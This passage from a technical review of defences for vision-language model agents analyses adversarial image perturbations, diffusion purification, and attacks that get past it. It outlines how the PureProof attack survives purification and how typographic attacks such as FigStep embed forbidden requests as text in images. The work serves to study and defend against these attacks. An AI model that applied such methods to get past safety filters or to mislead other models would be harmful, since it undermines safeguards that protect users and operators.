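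#### Perturbations that survive but fail

Lin and colleagues also measured how much of each low-frequency perturbation remained after purification. On the product photo, a median of 91% of the perturbation's energy remained with DC and 62% with a fixed noise time of 0.4, which agrees with the frequency model.

Yet most of these attacks failed. Without a defence, the low-frequency perturbations alone fooled the agent on 41 of the 60 pages. With DC, robust accuracy was 87.5%, even counting the most damaging of the eight perturbations on each page. Most of the low-frequency perturbations must therefore have stopped working even though they kept nearly all their energy.

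Ordinary web processing had a similar effect. When the researchers halved the size of the photos, compressed them with JPEG and enlarged them again, the low-frequency perturbations fooled the agent on only 2 pages. Halving the size of a photo leaves coarse patterns largely in place, so the processing is unlikely to have worked mainly by removing the perturbations. The attacker had optimised them for the exact pixels that the undefended model would receive, and their effect may have depended on details that any processing disturbs.

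An attacker who optimises through the purifier can search for perturbations that still work after purification. The drop to 57.5% under the adaptive attack suggests that such perturbations can often be found, although that attack also tried patterns that were not low-frequency.

### Attacks built to withstand purification

An attacker may be able to prepare for purification without access to the target model. *PureProof* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack, which makes a vision-language model give a chosen answer even when a diffusion purifier processes the image first.

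The attack replaces the full purification process with the diffusion model's one-step estimate of the clean picture, which avoids computing gradients through every step of the purifier. It then adds noise to the intermediate estimates again and optimises over the results, so the perturbation depends less on any particular random draw. A further term encourages neighbouring estimates to agree.

Cao and colleagues report that the attack outperformed earlier ones against diffusion purification, on both open and commercial models, and remained highly effective when there was no defence. According to Lin and colleagues, the tests included Qwen3-VL-8B behind DiffPure and GDMP, on ImageNet pictures. The study does not show how such an attack would fare on a screenshot, where the attacker may control only one photo. Even so, a defender can't assume the attacker is unaware of purification, since the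 attack technique is public and does not require the exact purifier.

### Written words

An attacker can also put written text in the picture. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the picture as an iPod. These typographic attacks need no gradients, and anyone with a pen can carry one out. FigStep, a later attack, puts a forbidden request in the picture as text instead of in the prompt. According to Wang and colleagues, it was the only attack on which VLGuard, an earlier safety dataset, had been evaluated. Training on VLGuard teaches the model to respond safely and does not alter the picture.

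A treatment that keeps ordinary text readable will also keep a misleading word of the same size and contrast readable. On TextVQA, DC on tiles lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by only 4 points, so most of the writing in those photographs was still readable after purification. A false label in similar lettering should be readable too. Shrinking the picture to 256 by 256 pixels would make many small misleading words illegible, but the 35.7-point drop on clean images shows that it does the same to honest words.

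Blur likewise leaves thick letters readable, whatever they spell, and randomised smoothing can certify the wrong answer for an image containing a readable word, just as it can for one containing a dog used as a trigger. The certificate for the unaltered picture gives no protection in practice because adding the text changes the picture too much. If black letters on a white label cover 500 pixels and change each colour value by 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale, the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 31.

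This is a prediction about readability, and none of the experiments described so far tested a misleading word against blur, purification or smoothing. The closest is the attack on letter strokes by Lin and colleagues, which changed existing letters by at most 8/255 and added no new ones. A readable word may still fail to mislead, because the model has to give it more weight than the rest of the picture. A test would need pictures with true and false labels in the same lettering, and would count how often the model reads each label correctly and how often the false one changes its answer.
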